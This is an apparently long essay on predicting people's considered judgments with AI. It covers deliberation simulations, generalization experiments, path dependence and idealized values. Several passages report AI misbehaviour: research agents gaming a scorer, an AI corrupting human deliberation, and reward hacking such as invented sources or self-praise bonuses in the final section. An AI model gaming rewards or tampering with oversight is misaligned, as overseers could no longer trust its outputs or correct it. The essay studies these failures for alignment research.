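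The clearest errors were on five questions about supporters of the opposing party, such as whether they think clearly. In the table, a negative change means less hostility. The last column shows how far each predicted change was from the real one.

| | Average change | Distance from the real change |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | −0.21 | – |
| No-change baseline | 0 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 |
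| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 |

All five models did worse than a prediction of no change. DeepSeek came close to matching it only because its answers barely moved. Three models' answers moved in the right direction but five to seven times too far. GPT-5.1's answers became more hostile, while the voters' became less so. GPT-5.1 did better on policy, where its answers moved in the wrong direction on 12 of 47 questions.

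Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. The GPT-5.1 and Gemini personas each became 0.75 points less hostile, more than three times the change among real voters. Some of the predicted change therefore did not come from the arguments. The hold-out procedure should include a similar control for any model that reads new material, because a model that moves in the right direction after reading unrelated articles has not predicted the effect of deliberation.

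Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, used a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among people who chose a side, 57.0% wanted to resume before receiving any information. That share rose to 59.3% after they studied the issue and was 59.2% after a three-day meeting. The researchers gave each of six models 498 personas based on real survey respondents. The personas read summaries of both sides' arguments, then debated in groups of six.

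The simulated debates ended with between 31% and 49% in favor of resuming, depending on the model. Even the closest result was 10 points too low. A forecaster who repeated the first survey's result would have been off by 2 points, and one who repeated the second's would have been off by 0.1.

The models' initial levels of support were wrong, ranging from 29% to 89%, and so were the changes. Support moved by up to 18 points during the debates, although it had hardly moved at the real meeting. Most of this movement didn't depend on discussion. When the personas couldn't see one another's arguments, their final support differed from the debate result by at most 9 points. They were also less likely to accept an argument from a fellow participant than the same argument with no source. When the researchers presented it as the persona's own earlier statement, 81–93% switched sides.

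All six models had learned that the real panel recommended resuming construction, which could have helped them on this test, but they didn't use this information when they played the participants. Giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than 2 points closer to the real result.

Neither study settles how well language models can predict considered judgments. Wali and Tayyab tested models from 2024 and 2025. Jang and colleagues used newer ones, including a GPT-6 model, but turned off the models' reasoning. Their simulated debate was also much simpler than the real meeting, which had experts and moderators. More importantly, both studies had models simulate a deliberation without first training them on how people's opinions had changed in other polls. A direct test would train a model on the before-and-after answers from many deliberative polls and have it predict the results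 of a new one.

Such a test should cover individuals as well as averages. In the Korean poll, a stable percentage could hide many people switching in opposite directions, and the figures leave out undecided respondents. The organizers released individual answers only from the first survey, so outsiders can't check predictions about particular people.

### Predicting later moral views from earlier texts

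Historical texts cover much longer periods than any experiment. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of text from the 13th to the 21st century and used it to train a separate set of language models for each century. To compare the models' values, the researchers asked thousands of questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews and summarized the answers as 19 numbers.

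In the PG-Predict test, an algorithm receives preferences from one century after another and must produce a model whose values resemble those of later centuries. The simplest method follows the current century's values and serves as a no-change baseline. The others extend the trend from earlier centuries, using a first-order formula or a more elaborate second-order one. The researchers combined each method with RLHF and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferences without a separate reward model. In the table, higher scores are better, and each range covers two versions of a method.

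| Method | With RLHF | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Follow current values | 16.8–23.3 | 31.3–31.7 |
| First-order extrapolation | 5.1–27.2 | 31.0–31.3 |
| Second-order extrapolation | 18.1–29.5 | 29.8–30.1 |

Following current values produced the best score overall. Extrapolation helped in some of the RLHF runs, but those scores varied widely. Qiu and colleagues say that drastic drops in performance usually came from training that damaged a model's ability to follow instructions. They call the results exploratory. Nine centuries provide only a few changes from which to learn a trend.

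Another weakness of the test is that all the historical models started as versions of Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text. A model of the 16th century may therefore contain traces of 20th-century text. The researchers also acknowledge that their models reflect historical changes in values only to a limited extent.

Training a model from scratch on old texts would avoid the leak. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) uses a model trained only on English text published before 1930. People try to guess its answers to 12 moral questions relevant both in 1930 and today. The experiment doesn't test whether the model can predict later opinions, but researchers could use the same model to test this over almost a century.

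Even perfect predictions of later views may not be predictions of considered judgments, because views can change for reasons other than reflection. Between 1930 and today, one generation replaced another, and people's wealth, laws and technology changed. If Alice's great-grandmother had started reflecting on a moral question in 1930 and continued for 96 years, she might have reached a conclusion quite unlike the one most people hold now. ProgressGym can test predictions of how a culture's values change, but historical records don't show what people in that culture would have concluded by thinking for longer.

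### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

Another way to imitate the problem is to vary the difficulty of the questions instead of the thinking time. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models on easy questions, such as high school science, and tested them on hard ones, such as college science. They measured success as

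(accuracy after easy training − accuracy without training) / (accuracy after hard training − accuracy without training).

If a model gets 50% of the hard questions right without training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, easy training has recovered 80% of the possible gain. In most of the researchers' experiments, easy training recovered between 70% and 100% of the gain. They noted that this might fall if the difficulty gap between the training and test questions became large enough.

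Later work found such a decline. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions from the results of thousands of language models and divided six datasets into ten levels each. A model trained on one level usually improved most on neighboring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap grew, and in some cases training made the model worse. Earlier studies had mostly used human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, which had little to do with difficulty for models. Their "hard" sets may therefore have contained many questions that were easy for a model.

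The training method may also explain part of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training only on easier problems improved performance on harder ones with every method it tried except plain supervised fine-tuning. But when the problems required the same procedure in a different form, training had little effect or made performance worse.

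This suggests that, for time budgets, the kind of work people do matters as well as the amount. A predictor trained on short budgets has a reasonable chance of predicting Alice's judgment after an hour if she spends that hour doing more of the arithmetic she began in the first minute, but if she spends it interviewing an economist, the training data contains nothing similar.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

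In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to do a task, used its imperfect answers to train a much larger one, and compared the larger model with a copy trained on correct answers. If the small model gets 60% right and the copy gets 80%, a larger model that gets 70% has recovered half the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. An adjustment that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. The results were much poorer when the models predicted which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to predicting human judgments.

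Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results could be too optimistic. The large models' training text already contained human-level answers to such tasks, so a weak teacher only had to bring out what the models had learned. Large models have also learned much more about human mistakes than about small models' mistakes, so they may easily imitate the mistakes in labels that people provide.

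Performance can also suffer when the teacher labels unfamiliar material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weaker model on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs distorted in 19 ways. A stronger model trained on those labels did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 distortions. Using several teachers and learning how much to rely on each improved the results considerably.

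The highest scores so far come from an experiment in which AI agents did the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two people spent seven days tuning existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a total of 800 hours and recovered 97%. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding. One of the agents' methods brought no clear improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model.

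The experiment also shows how a hold-out test can fail. The agents couldn't see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which helped them find shortcuts. On mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right and didn't use the teacher at all. The researchers disqualified the cheating entries they found, but repeated scoring can also favor methods that happen to suit one test set. A team predicting slow judgments should therefore hold back some of those judgments for a single final test.

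A stronger model can still learn a lot from a weaker one. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a small model trained in mathematics helped a larger one raise its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 38.9 to 56.5. The small model itself scored 51.8.

In these experiments, the stronger model scores better when it is right where its teacher is wrong. A predictor of Alice's judgments, however, has to reproduce her mistakes, so the experiments are more relevant if her slow judgment is used only as an approximation of the truth.

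### When the hidden judgment is wrong

Researchers will often use Alice's answer after a day as a substitute for the truth or for her idealized verdict, and in that role it can be wrong. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that people who have a physics PhD or are studying for one can get as many as 40% of specialized problems wrong, even though the problems have objective answers.

Mistakes in the hidden judgments can make a worse predictor look better. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and 20% of the judgments are wrong. A predictor that is always right will agree with only 80% of the judgments, while one that reproduces every human mistake will agree with all of them but be right only 80% of the time.

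Researchers can estimate how often slower judgments are wrong by including questions with known answers and giving people the same time for them as for the others. Suitable questions include the Fermi questions, mathematical problems with proven solutions, and forecasts of events that have since been settled, as long as people can't look up the answers. If people get 20% of these wrong after a day, they probably get about 20% of similar questions wrong in the same time.

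The researchers can then correct the predictor's score. Let a be the predictor's true accuracy and e the error rate of the labels. If the two make mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

A = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

Solving for the accuracy gives

a = (A − e) / (1 − 2e).

With 74% agreement and a 20% error rate among people, the predictor is right 90% of the time. The correction fails if the predictor has learned people's mistakes. For a predictor that copies every mistake, the formula gives an impossible accuracy of 133%. Copying fewer mistakes could give a figure that is too high but still believable, so the known-answer questions should also be used to check whether the predictor and the people tend to make the same mistakes.

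Overconfident labels, like those from the pilot by Evans and colleagues, cause a similar problem. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves limits on a strong model's calibration that depend on how well calibrated its weaker teacher is.

Panels of experts can help when no answer key exists. If each expert is wrong 20% of the time and they err independently, the majority of a panel of five will be wrong only about 6% of the time. Shared mistakes reduce this advantage, and researchers can measure by how much by also giving the panel some of the questions with known answers.

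Researchers can also give experts more time for a random sample of the hidden judgments. Lagerros and colleagues had Van Nostrand spend another three hours on each of two claims and reported that her evaluations appeared highly consistent. Two claims are too few to estimate an error rate. If a panel spent five times as long on 50 judgments and overturned 5 of them, the estimated error rate would be 10%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

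A panel's verdict after five days is still a judgment, and its members may share a mistake that more time together would not reveal. Researchers can estimate how common such mistakes are by checking verdicts on factual questions against known answers, but on questions of value they can only compare verdicts with judgments that took even longer.

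## When there may be no verdict to predict

The notation h*(x) gives every question exactly one idealized verdict, but some questions might have several, or none.

### Three situations

Suppose Alice spends an hour trying to work out whether 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is prime, and still can't tell. If she divided it by every odd number in turn, one a minute without stopping, she would find after about 184 years that it is divisible by 193,707,721, so it isn't prime. Any correct method leads to the same answer. The verdict exists even though Alice will never reach it by hand, and a computer can predict it almost immediately.

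Some questions of value may have no single verdict to predict. Suppose Alice holds three conflicting beliefs, taken from an example in Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). She thinks that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that she may buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases are morally alike. If she reflects, she will have to give up at least one of these beliefs. If she first reads an argument about poverty, she decides that she may not buy the suit. If she first reads a defense of special duties to people nearby, she decides that distance matters and that she may buy it. Either way, she ends up with consistent views that she sees no reason to revisit. Unless one reading order is better than the other, the two verdicts on whether she may buy the suit are equally legitimate.

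Bob has no verdict about where to vacation. He prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. He starts with New York and switches every minute to the city he likes better than his current choice. He picks Los Angeles after one minute, San Francisco after two, and New York again after three. We can predict his answer after any number of minutes (New York after 60, Los Angeles after 61), but his answers never settle. Carlsmith expects people to break such a loop once they see that it could cost them money. Bob might then have several possible verdicts, depending on which preference he drops.

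If half of a group says yes after an hour and half says no, with more time they might all reach the same answer, settle on different answers, or keep changing their minds. It is hard to tell which from judgments made at a single time budget.

### Concepts that arrive late

Some answers stay the same for as long as people study a question with the concepts they have. On the podcast AXRP, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives energy and inertial mass as examples of concepts that needed Newton's physics to make sense (*Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, 2022). They stopped making sense when physicists discovered that the speed of light is constant. Physicists asked in 1850 whether a body's mass changes with its speed would have answered no after a minute, a day or a month of thought. Relativity later split the question in two, because a body's rest mass stays the same while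 its resistance to acceleration grows with speed.

More judgments from people given up to a month would only have made the answer look more certain. Data can help if the concept already exists but people take a long time to reach it. Researchers could teach it to a random half of the participants, or compare beginners with people who have studied the subject for years. If nobody has the concept yet, the best they can do is check how often similar questions that seemed settled later became unsettled. An oracle may not help either, since a person who lacks a concept may never think to ask about it.

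It may also be unclear how to apply an old concept to a new case. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) describes working this out as a large part of what philosophers do. He doubts there is a single correct way to extend our moral practices to the use of pigs in medical experiments. Different people could extend the same values in different ways, so Alice might know everything about pigs and still have more than one verdict open to her.

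### Path dependence

Alice's decision about the suit is path-dependent, meaning it depends on the order in which she meets the arguments. A model from probability theory called Pólya's urn shows how far this effect can go. Suppose Alice starts with one reason for yes and one for no, then meets a series of ambiguous considerations. The chance that she takes the next one as a reason for yes equals the share of yes among the reasons she has already accepted. If she takes the first as a reason for yes, that share rises to 2/3, which makes her more likely to take the second the same way. The share eventually settles, and all final values between 0% and 100% are equally likely.

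If Alice's share is near 50% after 97 considerations, the total change still to come has a standard deviation of only 5 points. Someone watching her would correctly say that her opinion had nearly settled. But if many people had started where she did, their shares would by then have a standard deviation of 29 points. A predictor could therefore forecast correctly where Alice is heading on her present route, even though other routes would have taken her somewhere else. The average over all routes stays at 50% throughout, so it doesn't reveal how much the outcome depends on the route.

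In the urn model, people whose first consideration favored yes average 67% from then on, and the others average 33%, no matter how long they deliberate. Researchers could test for this path dependence by giving two random groups the same arguments in opposite orders and measuring the gap between them after different amounts of deliberation. A gap of 33 points after an hour, 12 after a day and 4 after a week would suggest that the order stops mattering. If the gap stayed near 33 points, the path dependence would probably last.

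This works only for differences that begin within the top budget. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who leave the same spot in directions 5 degrees apart are less than a meter from each other after 10 meters, but almost 9 miles from each other after 100 miles. Forethought argues that people have done so little moral reflection that their agreement today is weak evidence about where they would end up.

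### When reflection changes the person

Reflection can also change what Alice values. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruistic readers into egoists, who then think egoism is the better view. If reading the novel counts as gaining insight rather than being brainwashed, it belongs in Alice's reflection and her verdict is egoism; otherwise, she should leave it out.

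Experiments could show how many readers change their minds and whether they later change back. They could also test whether the same method would have worked for any message, which is one possible sign of manipulation. But people's attachment to their hometowns shows the same sign, since they would have loved another town if they had grown up there. Asking the readers won't settle whether the change was legitimate, because those who have become egoists will approve of it.

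Even a series of changes that each look like improvements can end badly. In *Values determined by “stopping” properties*, Armstrong warns that if we define reflection only by where it stops, it can drift arbitrarily far from where it began. In his example, two players each name an amount of money and receive it, and the one who names the lower amount gets two euros extra. Both start at 100 euros and can change their amounts in steps of 50 cents. The first player drops to 99.50 and would receive 101.50. The second would now get 100 by staying put but 101 by dropping to 99. They go on undercutting each other until one names 0 and the other 0.50. Together they receive 2.50 euros, although they could have had 200 by staying at 100.

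Armstrong's remedy is to penalize reflection that moves too far from the person's original values. Commenters objected that a large change need not be a loss, because Alice might not mind losing her taste for literature as long as she still cared about reducing suffering. They also objected that there is no neutral way to measure the distance. A study could still compare people's final views with their original ones, instead of only with the previous step, and ask people in advance which changes they would consider a loss.

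### Reflection that never settles

Philosophers usually define reflective equilibrium as the state in which a person no longer wants to revise their views. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Armstrong objects that this definition tests a morality only by its own standards. Many different moralities could pass that test, and errors are likely to end the process too early. Suppose Alice is trying to reconcile preserving traditional cultures with individual freedom. If she abandons either value at any point, she is unlikely to return to it, and her answer will be stable because the conflict is gone.

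Other people might never stop changing their minds. Some of Armstrong's commenters suggested that values adapt to circumstances and will therefore keep changing as long as society does. Researchers can look for this by counting reversals. Suppose the longest time budget is one week, and 10% of people reversed their answer when their time doubled from half a week to a week. If the rate stays at 10% per doubling, 65% of people will reverse at least once over the next ten doublings, or almost 20 years, and reversals will continue indefinitely. If the rate instead halves with every doubling, no more than 10% of people will ever reverse again.

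With 400 people, the standard error of a 10% rate is 1.5 points. Data from several doublings could therefore easily show whether the rate has been falling, but not whether it will keep falling, since curves that agree up to a week may differ later. A low rate could also mean that people have given up one of the conflicting values, as Alice did.

How people reflect also matters. Some protect certain convictions and use reflection mainly to work out the details, which makes their conclusions easier to predict. Others keep everything open in the hope that the right answer will become obvious once they know enough. If it never does, they will have to eventually commit to an answer or keep reflecting forever.

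### A thousand years of thought

Armstrong's *Assuming we’ve solved X, could we do Y* describes an argument he had with David Krueger, another AI researcher. Krueger wanted to discuss whether debates between AI systems could help build safe AI, and he suggested taking the definition of human values for granted. They had in mind the answers people would give if they could ponder a question for thousands of years. Armstrong objected that this definition leaves out the conditions under which people ponder. If an AI could trick or coerce them, the definition would solve nothing. If the definition already specified what counts as trickery, it would solve much of the problem they had meant to discuss.

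Krueger replied that researchers can separate the definition of what we want from the method of approximating it. He proposed defining it by "arbitrarily long deliberation", in which one person takes as much time as they like. Whether a system with AI helpers can make the same decision in seconds is then a separate question. He saw no direct way to test this on decisions that would take a person billions of years. He also thought it reasonable to assume, for the sake of discussion, that manipulation can be defined in principle. Armstrong agreed that the separation was useful but didn't think anyone could fully separate the two yet.

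A description like "a thousand years of thought" leaves many details unspecified. Alice might be alone and become lonely, or have company that influences her. If the rest of the world stands still while she thinks, no cause is urgent, and she may care less about solving problems than she would in ordinary life. She may or may not be allowed to improve her memory, consult an AI or compete with others for status. Ten yes-or-no details like these would produce 1,024 different versions of the thousand years.

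Researchers can vary some of these details in week-long deliberations, for example by having some people deliberate alone and others in groups. If the answers differ, the original question was incomplete. Even if they don't, the details may still matter in a deliberation lasting a thousand years. But data can't show which of the 1,024 versions we ought to ask about.

Even a fully specified process could be impossible to predict. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined a brain with a hidden function H and a hidden state S, neither of which its owner can observe. At each step the brain computes

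(new S, output) = H(old S, input)

and carries the new S over to the next step. H is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that the results look random. The brain's output after a million steps is a definite fact, but someone who had seen only the first thousand outputs couldn't predict it. H stands for philosophical deliberation, and S for whatever deliberation uses and changes in a person's mind without their noticing.

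Krueger thought that a person with AI helpers should do at least as well as the same person alone with the same amount of time, because the person can ignore their advice. This doesn't help someone who has only seconds to predict the result of a million steps. Tests on other questions might not reveal the problem, because they may not include such hard cases. The judgments people reach after minutes of thought are partly predictable, so human thought is not always this chaotic. We don't know whether centuries of philosophical thought would be this chaotic.

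### Who chooses the procedure

If the details of the procedure matter, somebody has to choose them. For a factual question, the best procedure is the one most likely to find the truth. In a 2021 essay, Carlsmith examines the view that something is valuable for Alice if, and because, an idealized version of her would value it. On this view, the procedure's result makes an answer right, so there is no independent right answer to test the procedure against. He considers three ways of choosing a procedure and finds problems with all of them.

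One problem with treating full information as the best procedure for everyone is that a mind able to hold all the facts would be nothing like Alice's. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of tiny mirror-like machines performing computations that Carlsmith can't understand. He has no way to tell whether this being has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong. Facts also don't determine how much weight to give each value, so two fully informed versions of Alice could still disagree.

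We could instead use the procedure that Alice favors now, but she may be torn between several, or favor one that locks in her beliefs before she has learned much. Using the procedure she would favor after being idealized is circular, because we need a procedure to find out which one that is. It also isn't enough that a procedure would lead Alice to approve of it, because anyone who could brainwash her into wanting nothing but paperclips could probably also make her regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

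More checking doesn't solve the problem. If we define Alice's values by what ten copies of her would conclude in a thousand years, we can always ask why we didn't use a hundred copies or a billion years. Carlsmith concludes that people can't leave the choice of values entirely to their idealized selves and at some point have to decide for themselves. They can still treat these selves as advisers and trust some more than others. His argument undermines the idea of a single authoritative verdict on questions of value, but it allows us to predict what a clearly described procedure would lead Alice to say, as long as she decides how much that should count.

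### Using what people actually conclude

Christiano once defined an AI's goal through an imaginary process in which people deliberate with the help of an immensely powerful computer. He later tried to do without hypothetical reflection by defining values as what people actually conclude. He wants to avoid even asking what they would have said if they had stayed safe. Under this proposal, the AI protects people, keeps their options open, lets them deliberate however they like, and does what they want once they have worked it out.

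An AI could score well by corrupting people's deliberation, so Christiano adds a check at short intervals, for instance every hour. At each check, people look at who they have become and estimate how much of what they value has been lost since the last one. When they are wise enough, they also score the AI's conduct from 0 to 100%. The AI's total is this score multiplied by the share of value kept in each interval. If Alice loses 0.001% every hour, 92% is left after a year. If a robot kills and replaces her, the share for that hour is zero, which makes the total zero.

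Under this definition, nobody has to describe an imaginary thousand years, and path dependence no longer produces several verdicts, because only one history takes place. But accidents in that history can affect the verdict. If Alice's conclusion depends on which of two books she reads first, it may depend on which one the library had in stock.

One participant in the discussion objected that real deliberation, unlike hypothetical deliberation, can't be isolated from decisions the AI makes before people have finished thinking. The hourly check also has to detect any tampering the AI is capable of, and Christiano considers this the core of the safety problem. He sees many problems with multiplying the scores but thinks the general direction is promising.

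The conclusions people actually reach give a predictor a well-defined target, but it may take decades to find out whether a prediction was right. If people act on the prediction in the meantime, their actions may change what they conclude.

### When a shorter reflection is enough

Many questions have a clear answer even if idealized judgments disagree on others. Carlsmith thinks his possible idealized selves would disagree about a lot, but none of the plausible ones would want him to devote his resources to eating bricks or torturing cats. Armstrong suggests working with similarly modest assumptions, such as that most human values rule out the extinction of all intelligent life. In his 2026 essay, Carlsmith adds that cases where a concept gives no clear answer are often less important. For example, if Alice values life, it may be unclear whether she should value a self-copying pattern in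 a simple computer simulation, but the pattern also lacks much of what she cares about in living things.

People who agree on simple cases can still disagree on others. Forethought points out that people with very different ideas of a good life agree about health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. If technology let people design lives in detail, a life of maximum pleasure would look less and less like one that satisfied as many preferences as possible. Alice's verdict on curing a disease could therefore be stable while her verdict on how people should live in a thousand years is still unsettled.

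For many decisions, a large but finite amount of deliberation may be enough. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that governments could set aside a month to reflect on how to handle advanced AI, and use it to decide whether they need longer. A convention could adopt a constitution for one year and then renegotiate it. Nobody would have to know in advance whether the process would take months or thousands of years. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also rejects the assumption that human flourishing must lead to a coherent endpoint. It contrasts its approach with coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people were wiser and had more time to deliberate.

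*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, a rational agent can expect to benefit from refining its values if the cost is reasonable. The agent then has to decide when to stop. Suppose another month of thought would cost a foundation $10,000, and a better decision would be worth an extra $200,000. The month is worthwhile if it has more than a 5% chance of leading to the better decision. The foundation can work this out without knowing what it would conclude after a million years of thought, or whether it would ever reach a conclusion.

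### Agreement between different routes

If many different routes of reflection lead Alice to the same verdict, that verdict is probably stable. Forethought expects that advanced AI will let each person run billions of simulated reflections with different starting points and methods. If just 20 reflections all agree, and their routes are a random sample of those Alice considers acceptable, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of the acceptable routes lead to a different verdict. This calculation fails if the routes share an error, for example because the same model simulated all of them.

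People can also come to agree for reasons that have little to do with reflection. The philosopher Michael Smith has argued that moral debates tend to end in agreement, and that this supports objective moral facts. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* responds with explanations that don't involve moral facts. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. A good sample of routes should therefore vary the social pressure on Alice as well as the arguments she reads.

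### Predicting several verdicts or none

A predictor can use the same idea to show which kind of uncertainty it has. Suppose it estimates the probability that Alice will end at yes on each of many routes. For one question, it gives 50% on every route. For another, it gives 100% on half of the routes and 0% on the other half. The average is 50% both times, but in the first case the predictor doesn't know what Alice would conclude, and in the second it knows that her conclusion depends on the route. If p is the probability of yes, we can separate the two by splitting the uncertainty, p(1 − p), into two parts:

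uncertainty of the average = average uncertainty within routes + variance between routes.

The first question gives 0.25 = 0.25 + 0, and the second gives 0.25 = 0 + 0.25. More research or computation may reduce the uncertainty within routes, but the variance between routes will remain unless we have a reason to rule out some routes.

The predictor could also list every verdict that at least 5% of the routes lead to. For the 21-digit number, the list would contain only "not prime", and for the suit it would contain both answers. For Bob's vacation, the predictor should give no final verdict and report that his answers cycle. Researchers can check the calibration of these lists against held-out judgments, but the lists also need to be short, because a list of every possible answer is never wrong.

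A predictor should sometimes abstain and let a person decide. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as having to consult Alice, and she can settle the matter, the system should consult her whenever its answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. Carlsmith notes that a well-behaved AI can often just ask people when it is unsure about a philosophical question. Alice can give only her current view, which may differ from what she would conclude after long reflection. But if her verdict depends on how she reflects, she can at least say which ways of reflecting she trusts.

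### Questions to ask about a case

Before extrapolating a judgment, it helps to ask:

1. Would a calculation, a proof or an observation settle the question? If so, there is a verdict, and the only difficulty is finding it.
2. Can we describe the reflection well enough that someone could begin it tomorrow? If we can't say who is reflecting, with what help and under what conditions, we haven't yet specified what to predict.
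3. When similar people meet the same arguments in different orders, do their answers move closer together as they get more time? If the gap persists, we should expect more than one verdict.
4. Do people change their minds less often with each doubling of the budget? If not, it makes more sense to predict their answer at a stated budget than a final verdict.
5. Could a new concept split the question or make it meaningless? The younger the field, the less we should rely on an answer that has stayed the same so far.
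6. If we told Alice today how she would come to change her values, would she accept the change as her own? If she wouldn't, a correct prediction of her later view gives her little reason to adopt it now.
7. Would the remaining verdicts lead to different decisions? If they all recommend the same action, we can take it without knowing which of them Alice would reach, or whether she would ever settle on one.

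## Training an AI on predicted verdicts

Forecasting Alice's verdict does not change what she is judging. But if developers use such forecasts as a reward, the AI they are training will change its outputs to get more favorable forecasts. It can earn the same reward with work that Alice would approve of after long thought or with work that the predictor wrongly expects her to approve of.

### Picking the best of many outputs

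The simplest way to optimize a predicted verdict is to generate many outputs and keep the one with the highest prediction. Let Q be an output's true quality, the verdict Alice would reach, and let E be the predictor's error, so the output's score is Q + E. Suppose Q and E are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning output scores about 3.5 on average.

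The expected quality of an output with a given score is

score × variance of Q / (variance of Q + variance of E).

With equal variances, half of the winner's score comes from quality and half from error, about 1.8 points each. The predictor's errors averaged zero over all 100 outputs, but it usually overrated the winner.

If the predictor's error, E, has a standard deviation of 2, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs scores about 5.6, of which only 1.1 is quality. The less accurate predictor therefore gives its top output a higher score, even though that output is worse. The errors may be larger for outputs unlike those in the predictor's training data.

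In both cases, searching longer still improves true quality, but more slowly than the scores rise. Quality falls only if the errors favor bad outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a predictor that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so its error does no harm.

Suppose one output in 1,000 uses a trick, such as a convincing but invented source. The predictor scores these outputs 8, but Alice would check the source and rate them −2. The predictor's errors on the other outputs still have a standard deviation of 1.

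| Outputs compared | Winner's score, no trick | True quality, no trick | Winner's score, with trick | True quality, with trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.7 | −0.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 8.0 | −2.0 |

With 10,000 outputs to choose from, the highest-scoring output almost always uses the trick and is much worse than one picked at random. Researchers call this reward over-optimization. Someone who saw only the scores would think the longer search had worked better.

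### What happens when AIs optimize learned rewards

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an early case in which a reward model gave very high scores to descriptions of wedding parties. The GPT model trained on those scores steered its text toward a wedding whatever the prompt.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect systematically. Human ratings were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a large reward model as true quality. They trained other reward models to predict its choices, then optimized against those predictions. True quality first rose and then fell. When they picked the best of n outputs, it followed the formula

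gain in true quality = α√K − βK.

K is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the selected outputs are from what the AI normally produces. For the best of n outputs, K is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for n = 100. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Quality peaks when √K = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level when √K is twice as large.

The researchers chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 outputs, and it then predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000. This is a rare case of successful extrapolation, but the judge was a fixed model, whereas people can tire or change their minds. Gao and colleagues also note that their setup leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they want, which is the gap between fast and slow judgments.

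The same pattern appears in methods such as DPO that train no separate reward model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), correcting for answer length did not remove the pattern and may have made it worse.

More recent experiments use AI judges that grade answers against a rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to such a judge, for example a bonus for answers that praise themselves. In six of eight settings, the reward kept rising while the score without the added bias stalled or fell. The model began exploiting the bias at training step 68 in one setting and at step 478 in another, so a 400-step trial run in the second setting could have looked safe. Exploitation started earlier when the rewarded feature already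 tended to appear in good answers.

The damage could leave a model worse than it was before training. A model trained on medical questions scored 42.8 on a health benchmark before training, 47.4 after training without the self-praise bonus, and 36.1 after training with it. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points on 320 held-out examples, while its answers grew by an average of 86 words and included more citations and legal jargon.

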